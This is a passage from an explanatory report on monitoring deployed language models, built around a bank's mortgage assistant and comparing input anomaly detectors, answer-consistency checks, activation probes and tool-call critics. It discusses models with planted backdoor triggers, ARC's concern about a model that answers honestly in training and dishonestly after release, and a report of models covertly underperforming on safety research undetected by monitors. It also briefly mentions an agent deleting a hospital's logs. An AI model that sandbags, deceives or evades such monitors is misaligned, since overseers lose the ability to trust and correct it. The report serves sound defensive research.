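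The method can fail badly on short questions, which are what a bank's customers mostly send. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate maths problems from general-knowledge questions using a model fine-tuned for mathematics. The ratio for the question had an AUROC of 0.13, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They then let the model answer first, and the ratio for the answer, given the question, had an AUROC of 0.75. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the model produced a calculation that ended with "The answer is: 30". But with a model fine-tuned for law, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.13 on the same general-knowledge questions, while the ratio for the answer on its own had 0.89. Scoring the answer on its own was the only choice that beat guessing in every test, though it reached only 0.61 for the maths model on these questions.

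The base model is also a poor stand-in for text that is not natural language. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, and for these messages the plain probability had an AUROC of 0.960, against 0.866 for the ratio.

### Following a request through the model's layers

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) presents a way to keep a model within its domain without fine-tuning it. The method uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, to examine how the features in one layer lead to those in the next.

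The operator runs a sample of in-domain texts through the model. At each layer, an autoencoder converts the activations into about 16,000 features, and the operator averages their values over the tokens of each text. The operator discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest that remain. Across the sample, the operator counts how often feature i in one layer occurs together with feature j in the next, and turns the counts into probabilities p(j|i), with a small minimum for pairs that never occurred. The anomaly score of a new text is the average of −log p(j|i) over all its pairs of active features in adjacent layers. If the sample is about mortgages, a request for a poem should score higher than a mortgage question, because more of its pairs were rare or absent in the sample.

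The transitions add information. In one comparison, checking only which features were active gave an average AUROC of 0.84, and checking pairs from neighbouring layers raised it to 0.92. Shaheen and Mendelson also compared their method with the likelihood ratio, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The likelihood ratio was better, and almost perfect, when the reference was newsgroup posts and the outliers were quite different texts. When the reference and outliers were news articles from different sections, such as sport and business, the transition method had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 with the smaller model, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the likelihood ratio.

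On CLINC150 the transition method fell to 0.74 with the smaller model and 0.84 with the larger. Shaheen and Mendelson think different requests activate many of the same features because the features are too coarse to distinguish 150 highly specific purposes. A bank that wanted to allow questions about mortgage rates but block questions about mortgage fraud might have the same difficulty.

Some of the apparent errors involved articles with debatable labels. With business news as the reference, the monitor accepted an article about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly losses, which was labeled science and technology in the dataset. Whether a monitor should accept such an article depends on what the operator means by business news.

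The method requires the model's activations and a trained autoencoder for each layer, which customers of closed models rarely have. They can at least list the permitted subjects in the system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, 2026) describes steering by prompt as a promising first step but concludes that models urgently need further measures to stay within their assigned purpose.

### Distances between embeddings

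An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The bank can compute embeddings with a separate model, so this approach works even when the main model is closed. The simplest detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between each new text's embedding and a single mean of all the reference embeddings, so it needs no class labels.

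Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared this with a more elaborate detector that trains a small network on the local shape of the reference data, using 59 combinations of model and task in images and text. The better detector depended on the dataset when the models were weaker, but with stronger models both detectors improved and the gap between them nearly disappeared. An operator with a good embedding model may therefore gain more from improving the reference set than from trying other detectors. Even the elaborate detector added only 5.4 milliseconds per request to a language model with four billion parameters.

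How the operator reduces a text to a single embedding matters, because averaging over tokens can hide an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which normal texts have one token at (1, 1) and another at (−1, −1), while abnormal texts have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0). The paper replaces the plain average with a learned weighting that can pick out particular tokens. For a model that summarises BBC articles, and at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts, the share of outliers accepted fell from 27.8% with the best earlier method to 4.7%. For a translation model the improvement was small, from 77.1% to 70.4%. A bank that lets customers paste in long documents should test carefully whether its monitor misses short anomalies, since a malicious instruction may take up only one sentence.

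### Trust the Typical

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings for the harder task of stopping harmful prompts without training on any. Attackers keep inventing new attacks, so a classifier trained on known ones is always behind. The researchers argue that harmful prompts must deviate from typical language, and that a monitor should therefore learn only what safe use looks like. Their method, T3, adapts a detector for images from *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024).

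The reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. An appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf. Elsewhere the paper describes the supposedly safe responses in hh-rlhf as full of toxic content, so it is worth checking whether a reference set described as "safe" really is.

T3 computes three embeddings of each prompt with three different models. For each embedding, it draws a ball around every reference prompt that reaches as far as that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around each new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the batch. Four features then describe the new prompt:

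- **Precision** is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
- **Recall** is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if the new prompt's ball contains any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

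With three embeddings, this gives twelve numbers per prompt. To learn which values are normal, the researchers split the reference set in half and treat one half as new prompts. They fit a statistical model to the resulting numbers, and T3 flags a prompt whose numbers are improbable under that model.

T3's headline results are strong, with an AUROC of 0.994 and an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. The paper says T3 cuts false positives by up to 40 times compared with specialised safety models. On OffensEval, that comparison is with the classifier DuoGuard, which had an FPR@95 of 75.2%. The strongest competitor in the same results was Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, at 51.7%. T3's false positive rate was about 26 times lower than Perspective's on OffensEval and three times lower on a hate-speech collection, but Perspective did slightly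 better on Civil Comments, a set of online comments.

FPR@95 has two opposite definitions. Ganguly and colleagues describe it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures fit the reverse, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. On OR-Bench, which had 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, the two versions of T3 scored 22.17% and 25.17%. These are 133 and 151 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives either figure. Another test had 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, and its 4.35% is 2 out of 46. The second definition must therefore apply to these two tests, and it probably applies to the others. The table uses that definition and gives results for the version of T3 based on a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data.

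| Harmful examples | Safe examples | AUROC | Harmful examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | General collections | 0.99 | 2% |
| Civil Comments | General collections | 0.97 | 17% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | General collections | 0.96 | 17% |
| WildGuardMix (harmful or adversarial prompts) | General collections | 0.89 | 37% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | General collections | 0.81 | 59% |
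| XSTest (harmful requests) | General collections | 0.58 | 88% |
| OR-Bench, harmful part | OR-Bench, safe part | 0.93 | 25% |

### Whether T3 detects harm or a change of source

In all but the last row of the table, the safe and harmful examples come from different datasets. The safe examples are mostly instructions to an assistant, such as a request to explain photosynthesis, while the harmful examples in OffensEval are social media posts. A detector that only distinguished posts from instructions would do very well on OffensEval but be useless for finding hate speech on a social network. The results were much worse on HarmBench and XSTest, where the harmful examples are also requests to an assistant, although T3 did well on the direct requests in AdvBench.

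OR-Bench is a fairer test because it supplies both the safe and the harmful prompts, and models tend to refuse the safe ones by mistake. The researchers also replaced the general reference set with 3,500 of these safe prompts. T3's AUROC of 0.93 on this test is the best evidence that it detects more than a change of source. But it still missed a quarter of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard, a conventional classifier, missed 15%. The researchers also tried to separate the accepted responses in hh-rlhf from the rejected ones, which often differ by only a few words. Neither T3 nor any other method did better than chance.

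The tests in other languages have a similar weakness. T3's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, which the researchers take as a sign that harmful content looks alike in every language. But the safe examples all came from OpenAssistant rather than from harmless prompts in each language. A bank with Turkish-speaking customers would need to know how often T3 flags an ordinary question in Turkish.

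Some of T3's accuracy may also depend on having many harmful prompts in the batch. Precision and density compare a prompt only with the reference set, and with these two features alone the FPR@95 was between 21% and 35%. Adding recall and coverage, which also depend on the other new prompts, brought it below 2%. In a benchmark, an offensive post has many similar posts around it, so its ball is small and contains few reference prompts, which makes it look abnormal. In real traffic its neighbours would mostly be harmless questions, so its ball would be larger and more likely to contain reference prompts, and the post could look normal. The researchers ran T3 on batches of 32 requests inside a working inference system, where it added 1.5% to 6% to the running time, but they did not measure detection in that test.

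The choice of embedding model also mattered. With larger models, the FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2% to about 40%. Before relying on T3, an operator should therefore test it with the exact embedding models and batch sizes it plans to use, on harmful prompts mixed into ordinary traffic at a realistic rate. The test should include harmless texts in the same style as the harmful ones.

### How many alarms are real

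Even a detector as good as the headline result would raise mostly false alarms if harmful prompts were rare. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of safe ones, as the paper's own definition would imply for OffensEval. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is harmful, then out of one million prompts the detector would catch 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also flag 19,980 of the 999,000 safe ones. Fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real, and reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 700 hours.

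Under the definition that fits the published figures, the same result means T3 catches 98% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of safe ones. With 1,000 harmful prompts and 999,000 safe ones, that gives 980 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real at this ratio, a detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts could flag only about one in 1,050 safe prompts.

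Such a detector can still be useful as a fast first stage. Ganguly and colleagues suggest following it with a slower method that reasons about the intent behind borderline prompts. If the second stage kept 90% of the 950 true alarms and only 5% of the 19,980 false ones, 855 true and 999 false alarms would remain, so 46% would be true. This assumes that the second stage can recognise harmless prompts that the first stage flagged as unusual. If both stages flag odd wording, the improvement will be smaller.

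A monitor that only checks whether requests are on topic raises a much smaller share of false alarms, because off-topic requests are far more common than attacks. If 5% of the bank's million prompts have nothing to do with mortgages, the same detector catches 47,500 of them and wrongly flags 19,000 others, so 71% of its alarms are real.

### Narrow uses and open-ended assistants

The bank also loses little when its monitor is wrong. It wants its mortgage assistant to decline requests for poems, and a customer whose unusual but genuine question triggers an alarm can speak to an employee. A hospital that uses a model to summarise discharge letters is in a similar position, since it knows which departments write the letters and what a summary should contain. Neither needs an enormous reference set, since in several of the tests T3's AUROC levelled off at around 0.9 with 1,000 reference prompts,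 which a busy service could collect and review within days.

The developer of an open-ended assistant mostly cannot write such a reference down. Ganguly, Morningstar and their co-authors similarly wrote in *Forte* that, for models trained on broad data, it is hard to specify the process that generates the data or the inputs that would fall outside it. People also use these assistants for things that nobody anticipated. A monitor that measures distance from past use would flag a request for a wedding speech in the style of a shipping forecast, which is unusual but harmless. It would accept a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller from someone planning a murder if the question was worded like thousands of others.

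Developers can still choose a reference for one part of a service, such as an agent that only books travel or a tool that only makes payments. Shaheen and Mendelson consider such a system, where several specialised agents share the work and the monitor checks whether each request suits the agent that received it. The system can then pass a flagged request to another agent instead of refusing it, so false alarms do less harm.

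The bank knows the intended use but often cannot see the model's token probabilities or activations. The developer can see both but doesn't know which questions the bank wants to allow. Embedding detectors are the easiest for a deployer to run alone. For the other two methods, the developer would have to expose more of the model or run the monitor using a reference set that the bank supplies.

### New uses and when to refresh the reference

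When the bank launches a loan for home insulation, customers start asking about heat pumps and energy certificates. No reference prompt resembles these questions, so a monitor is likely to flag them just as it would flag an attack. T3 could flag them more as the product becomes popular, because each question about heat pumps would have more new prompts like it nearby, so its ball would shrink and contain fewer reference prompts.

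The rate of alarms can reveal such a change before anyone reads the prompts. If the bank sets the threshold to accept 95% of held-back reference prompts, it should expect to flag about 5% of normal traffic. With 20,000 independent prompts a week, chance would typically move that figure by only about 0.15 percentage points, so a rise to 8% means the traffic has changed. Someone then has to read a sample of the flagged prompts to find out whether the cause is a new product, a new group of customers, a change in the website or an attack.

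If the use is legitimate, the bank should first decide whether it wants the assistant to handle it, and then test the model on questions with known answers. Adding the new prompts to the reference set before this test would stop the alerts without showing that the model answers correctly. After the test, the bank can add reviewed examples, hold some of them back, and set the threshold again. It should also remove examples about products it no longer sells.

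Some refreshes can follow a schedule, for instance before the end of the tax year, while others should follow changes to the system. A new embedding model makes the old distances meaningless, so the bank has to recompute all the embeddings. A likelihood ratio needs a new threshold after any further fine-tuning, and feature transitions need new counts when the model changes. Shaheen and Mendelson advise operators to set thresholds on representative in-domain traffic, watch how errors change over time, combine the monitor with other filters, and add human review for high-stakes actions.

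Refreshing the reference set automatically is risky. If the system adds every recent prompt, an attacker can make an attack look normal by sending it repeatedly. Adding only the prompts that raised no alarm is little better, because attacks the monitor missed will enter the set and make similar ones harder to catch. A bank can limit both risks by having people review additions and by keeping an unchanged copy of the original set. If it runs the monitor with both the old and new sets for a few weeks, reviewers can concentrate on the prompts that the monitor flags only with the old set.

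## Monitoring what the model does: answers, internal states and actions

The bank's input monitor can flag an unusual question, but not a wrong answer to an ordinary one. The main alternative is to look for anomalies in the model's answers, in the internal activations behind them, or in the actions an agent takes with its tools. Such monitors come closer to detecting errors directly, but most also need examples of normal behaviour.

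### Disagreement among answers

Suppose a customer asks when the early-repayment charge on a mortgage ends. A model that has the date should give it every time, while a model that is guessing will probably give different dates when asked again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) bases a monitor on this difference. The monitor is meant to detect confabulations, the paper's term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib with identical instructions, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but incorrect one.

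Comparing the wording of the answers works poorly, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but mean the same thing. The method therefore groups answers by meaning:

1. The model answers the same question x several times (ten in the main experiments), with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A language model checks whether the answers imply each other. If A implies B and B implies A, they go into the same group.
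3. The operator adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, scales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy.

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) ln P(c|x), summing over all meanings c

If the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, the operator can use the share of answers in each group as P(c|x). In the researchers' tests, this worked about as well as using token probabilities.

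If ten answers fall into three meanings, with five, three and two answers, the semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they all had the same meaning, even a wrong one.

Ten answers can also miss uncertainty. If a model gives answers with the same meaning 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree about 60% of the time. The score is also calculated for the question as a whole rather than for the answer the customer received. When nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.33 whichever of the ten the customer saw.

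Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on trivia, general knowledge, biology, web-search questions and simple maths problems. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the wording. To make the models err often enough, the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers. The 0.790 figure may therefore not apply to a system like the bank's, which can retrieve the right document before it answers.

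Long answers need an extra step, because two paragraphs can agree on some facts and differ on others. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The entropy of the answers, averaged over each claim's questions, identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

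The grouping step can go wrong when answers differ only in precision. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. An operator has to decide how much precision matters, because "in June" and "on 30 June" may be equivalent in a conversation about holidays but not in one about a repayment deadline.

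Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives five wrong answers with the same meaning to a question on which it has had little training. The semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for a question the model knows well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data. If the bank's search tool retrieves last year's rate sheet, all ten answers will probably quote last year's rate.

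### Later tests of answer monitoring

More recent results for semantic entropy are weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or unsupported, on 17 datasets. The full comparison covered four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The study took five samples per question and used GPT-4o mini to judge which answers were wrong.

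The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models for six of the detectors. The version of SelfCheckGPT shown checks for contradictions between the model's main answer and its other samples. Perplexity here measures how improbable the answer is under the model's own probabilities, not how improbable the user's question is. Stated confidence is the confidence level the model outputs for its answer. The trained probe, SAPLMA, is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect wrong answers from the model's activations.

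| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Maths | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.60–0.63 (two models) |
| Entropy of the wording | 0.63–0.70 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.65–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.63–0.74 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.50–0.69 |
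| Trained probe | 0.74–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.86–0.93 |

On question answering, the entropy of the wording did better than semantic entropy with all four models, although semantic entropy had clearly beaten it in 2024. The later study used newer models and half as many samples, and it included multiple-choice questions and questions that came with the relevant passage. These differences could explain the reversal, but an operator can't tell from the two studies which of them mattered, and so can't assume that 0.79 will hold for a new model.

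Perplexity needs only one answer, so it also takes much less compute than any method based on repeated sampling. Semantic entropy with ten samples requires ten extra answers and between 18 and 90 checks of whether one answer implies another, depending on how many distinct meanings the answers have. Li, Fang and colleagues found that this extra work helped on some tasks but not on others.

Of the detectors in the table, the trained probe did best on question answering and tool calls with every model. But it was trained on one part of each dataset and tested on another part of the same dataset, so the test questions always came from the same source as its training examples, an advantage that an operator may lack.

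### Whether an output arises for the usual reason

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may still produce it by an unusual internal process. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed in 2022 that a monitor should look for this. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally, the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera because the diamond will be there. If the model foresees that a robber will replace the diamond with a perfect fake, it predicts the same picture for a different reason. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which here means getting the model to reveal what it has worked out about the robbery.)

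The operator would start with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The operator would then explain, in terms of the model's weights, why it predicts a diamond in those cases. Let f(x) measure how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear for input x, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the monitor estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] this explanation accounts for. If much of the difference remains unexplained, the monitor raises an alarm.

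This test differs from OOD detection because, as ARC points out, a model may process an ordinary-looking input abnormally and a strange one normally. A request for a wedding speech in the style of a shipping forecast could pass, because the model might write it in the same way as any other speech. ARC also hoped that such a monitor could catch a model that answered honestly during training for strategic reasons and dishonestly after release. However, ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation", and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible.

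Researchers have therefore tested simpler substitutes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tested anomaly detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with a planted quirk. The researchers fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named a character like Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate the two kinds of character on hard questions with names they had not seen. Because all the test questions were hard, a detector that reacted to difficulty alone would have failed.

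On arithmetic, the best detector for each task and model had an AUROC of at least 0.97. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the detectors averaged 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, and the best reached only 0.76 and 0.74. The best figures overstate what an operator could expect, because an operator would have to choose a detector without knowing the test results.

Some of the other poor results can be explained by something other than weak detectors. Llama never properly learned the quirk on three of the tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. It did learn the quirk on a task about city populations, where the detectors averaged 0.49, but the correct answers in that task were almost all "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, which the researchers had not intended. The sentiment task had neither problem, so it is the clearest failure.

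Trying more methods had limited benefit. Detectors that measured distances between activations gave nearly the same results as detectors that used sparse autoencoder features, with a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods designed to trace how parts of the network affect the output did not consistently beat simpler ones that used only activations.

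Detectors did better when given a whole batch of unlabelled test cases. For Mistral, the best average AUROC was 0.936 with the batch and 0.852 without it. A bank could use the batch method to review the previous day's conversations, but not to stop a wrong answer before it reaches a customer.

EleutherAI called its results on Llama "discouraging" in *MAD research update 2* and gave this line of work a lower priority. The detectors worked best where the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and these averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. Llama still followed the faulty rule often enough to matter. A change in behaviour can therefore be important to users but have only a small effect on the measurements these detectors use.

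### Testing which cases depend on the same weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) had more success with a different measurement in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They slightly alter the model's weights many times and record each altered version's loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new case. Since the correct answer to the new case is unknown, they use the original model's output as the label. If two cases depend on the same internal mechanisms, the same alterations should raise the loss on both.

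Suppose four altered versions of an image classifier have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 on a trusted photograph of an airplane. If their losses on a new photograph are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, and the classifier probably labels both photographs "airplane" for the same reason. If the new losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the correlation is 0, and the classifier may be labelling the new photograph "airplane" for a different reason, such as a small pattern planted as a trigger. In its basic form, the monitor averages the new photograph's correlations with all the trusted examples and flags a low average.

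The researchers tested this on language models they had trained to give a fixed hostile reply under a hidden condition and to answer normally otherwise. In the harder version, the condition was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected the hostile replies with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other comparison methods. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 in every language-model test.

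These figures probably overstate how useful the method would be. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had behaved as planned, so every abnormal case contained the same hostile sentence and no normal case did. An operator who knew the sentence could have found every abnormal case with a text search. A text search would not help with ARC's diamond, where the output looks the same in normal and abnormal cases.

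The image tests are closer to ARC's problem, because a planted trigger makes the classifier give an ordinary label such as "airplane". The researchers scored each method by combining attacks stopped with accuracy lost, where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best method for judging images one at a time scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. But they set each threshold to give the highest score, which requires knowing which images are abnormal. When the trigger appeared in only 0.1% of the classifier's training images, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

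Keenan and colleagues note that the method needs the model's weights and much more computing than measuring a distance between activations, so they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less computing. It also needs a set of examples for which the operator trusts the model's internal process as well as its output. In their tests, a few bad examples in this set did limited harm. But the bank can check whether an answer about mortgage rates was correct much more easily than whether the model reached it in the right way.

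### Probes and new data

Operators who have labelled examples of the behaviour they want to catch can train a probe on the model's activations, as in the comparison of hallucination detectors. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, and they can pick up information that is not obvious in the text of the answer. However, they may learn features of the training examples that have little to do with the behaviour.

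Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *False Sense of Security* with probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions, using activations from models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was always above 98% on held-back requests from the same two collections, but they reported falls of 15 to 99 percentage points on requests from other collections.

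Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on a new collection of harmless instructions, but by 56 to 99 points on two new collections of harmful requests. One probe missed every request in one of the harmful collections. The probes had mostly learned to classify unfamiliar requests as harmless, and missing a harmful request is more dangerous than flagging a harmless one.

The study measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, so part of the drop could come from a cut-off that doesn't suit the new source, as it did when the edema detector moved to a new hospital. An operator with a few labelled examples from the new source might recover some of the loss by adjusting the cut-off.

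In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently relied on phrasing typical of the collections of harmful requests. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

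A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests. Comparing a probe with such a classifier is a useful check for any operator who buys or builds one, because if word counts do equally well on the test data, the test has not shown that access to the model's activations adds anything.

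Probes that predict a model's errors from its activations have a similar problem. When Farquhar and colleagues trained such a classifier, it performed worse on questions from a different dataset. A probe is therefore a behavioural monitor with its own training distribution. But unlike the model's developer, the operator who trains the probe knows what is in that distribution and can test the probe on data from outside it.

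### Checking an agent's tool calls

An agent's actions are often easier to judge than free text. A tool call specifies a tool and a value for each parameter, such as the date of a flight. The agent's software can check each value before the tool runs, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, built a monitor for a common mistake. If a user writes "I want to fly to Sydney", an agent may book a flight from Melbourne on a date the user never mentioned. The call may be perfectly formed and the date valid, but the date is still wrong because nothing in the conversation supports it.

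Their monitor, the Latent Critic, is a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's own model. As the model writes a tool call, the critic processes the same text without changing the call. It then produces a short verdict, such as "ungrounded: date", meaning the agent made up the date. For training examples, the researchers had a second model simulate a user, reveal its wishes bit by bit, and record which facts it had disclosed. A person checked the labels in the test data.

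The table shows how well different monitors detected invented parameters. The agent used Qwen3-4B, and the new data came from a different collection of tools and tasks. The separate judge is another model of about the same size, trained on the same examples but given only the text.

| Monitor | AUROC, familiar kind of data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.62 |
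| Separate judge | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Latent Critic | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy did little better than guessing, and no better on new data. The agent tended to invent the same plausible value each time, so its samples agreed. On the same graphics card, the critic added 58 milliseconds to a tool call and the judge added 884 milliseconds, while semantic entropy with ten samples took more than 12 seconds.

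The critic's advantage on new data did not hold for every model. With an agent based on Llama, the critic's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.65 and the judge's from 0.90 to 0.63. An operator who had tested the critic only on Qwen would have expected much better results.

A specific alarm was more useful than a general one. On familiar kinds of task, the agent completed 16.4% of its runs without a monitor and 22.1% when the critic blocked suspect calls and named the invented parameter. With a general message that the system had blocked a hallucination, the agent completed 20.3%, and the system blocked 9.4% of correct calls instead of 2.9%.

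On the new tasks, the critic barely changed the success rate, which stayed near 2%. Only 27% of the failed runs contained an invented parameter or a wrong tool, the two errors the critic is meant to detect. The others failed for reasons such as badly formatted calls, values of the wrong type, or the agent's refusal to make a required call. Even a perfect critic would therefore have raised no alarm in about 73% of the failed runs. An AUROC for one type of error doesn't measure the share of all failures a monitor will catch.

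### Looking at a whole run

A monitor can detect some mistakes only by checking several actions together. Suppose an AI travel agent books a hotel room, loses track of the confirmation and books the same room again. Each booking matches the user's request, but the user now has two rooms. A monitor can catch this by comparing all the completed bookings with the original request instead of checking each one separately.

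Research on robots shows why unusual movement is an incomplete guide to failure. *TMT* (2026) considers models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and monitors that learn normal behaviour from trusted runs. Such a monitor may detect repeated failures to grasp an object or a gripper that opens unexpectedly. But a robot can also move smoothly towards the wrong object. A monitor that looks only for departures from past runs could miss this error, because each movement is plausible by itself and only the instruction shows that the goal is wrong. It could also raise a false alarm when a new task changes the robot's movements.

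### Whether behavioural monitors only move the problem

A sceptic could object that these methods have the same weakness as input monitoring. A detector of abnormal processing needs trusted cases, a probe needs labelled ones, and even semantic entropy needs a threshold set on a sample of questions. The probes for harmful requests and the Llama-based critic both did much worse on unfamiliar data, so an operator might need another monitor to detect when the first is unreliable. As with input monitors, most alarms from behavioural monitors can be false when errors are rare.

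This objection holds for monitors that learn from examples. But an operator can also judge an output by a rule or by its consequences, and neither method can be used to judge whether an input is novel. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant for the monthly payment on a 25-year loan of $200,000 at 6% interest. If the assistant replies $1,388.60 instead of the correct $1,288.60, a calculator will expose the error even if no customer has asked a similar question before. Similarly, tests can expose a fault in a program even if the request for it was unusual.

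But rules cover only what someone has written down, and consequences can appear too late. The agent that deleted a hospital's logs would have broken a rule against deleting medical records, if anyone had thought to include one. Without that rule, the hospital might not discover the loss until it needed the logs. Some advice can't be checked quickly either. Advice to fix a mortgage rate for five years, for example, may look good or bad depending on what interest rates do later.

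The quality of a model's work is especially hard to monitor because the operator needs to know how good the work could have been. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly failed to detect when a model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Choosing what to monitor

A bank that uses a closed model can monitor inputs, answers and actions, but usually not activations. It could check every tool call and calculation against rules, which takes little compute, and ask for repeated answers only when a wrong date or figure would have serious consequences. It could also keep its input monitor to turn away off-topic requests, which doesn't require predicting errors. The model's developer can also monitor internal states, and can track trends by averaging the scores from any of these monitors over many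 users.

The table compares the options. The entries for cost assume that the operator already has the model running.

| What the operator monitors | Catches | Misses | Cost | Needs access to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Off-topic requests, new kinds of text, gross faults such as corrupted files | Errors on familiar questions; ordinary requests that are wrong in context | Low; a few milliseconds with embeddings, plus upkeep of the reference set | Inputs and a reference set |
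| Answers, by repeated sampling | Guesses that change from one attempt to the next | Mistakes the model makes consistently | High; often five to ten extra answers per question | Repeated answers; token probabilities for some versions |
| Internal states, by comparison with trusted cases | Some planted behaviours, including ones with an ordinary-looking output | Changes that leave little trace in the activations | Low for distances between activations, high for altered weights | Activations or weights, and trusted cases |
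| Internal states, by trained probe | Errors or harmful requests similar to the labelled examples | The same problem in new wording or from a new source | Low to run; labelling takes work | Activations and labelled examples |
| Actions, by rule or trained critic | Invented parameters, broken rules, outcomes that don't match the request | Error types that no rule or critic covers; harm that appears only later | Low for rules; about 0.06 seconds per call for a built-in critic and 0.9 for a separate judge | Tool calls and the user's instructions; the model's weights for a built-in critic |

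## Measuring whether performance changes after release

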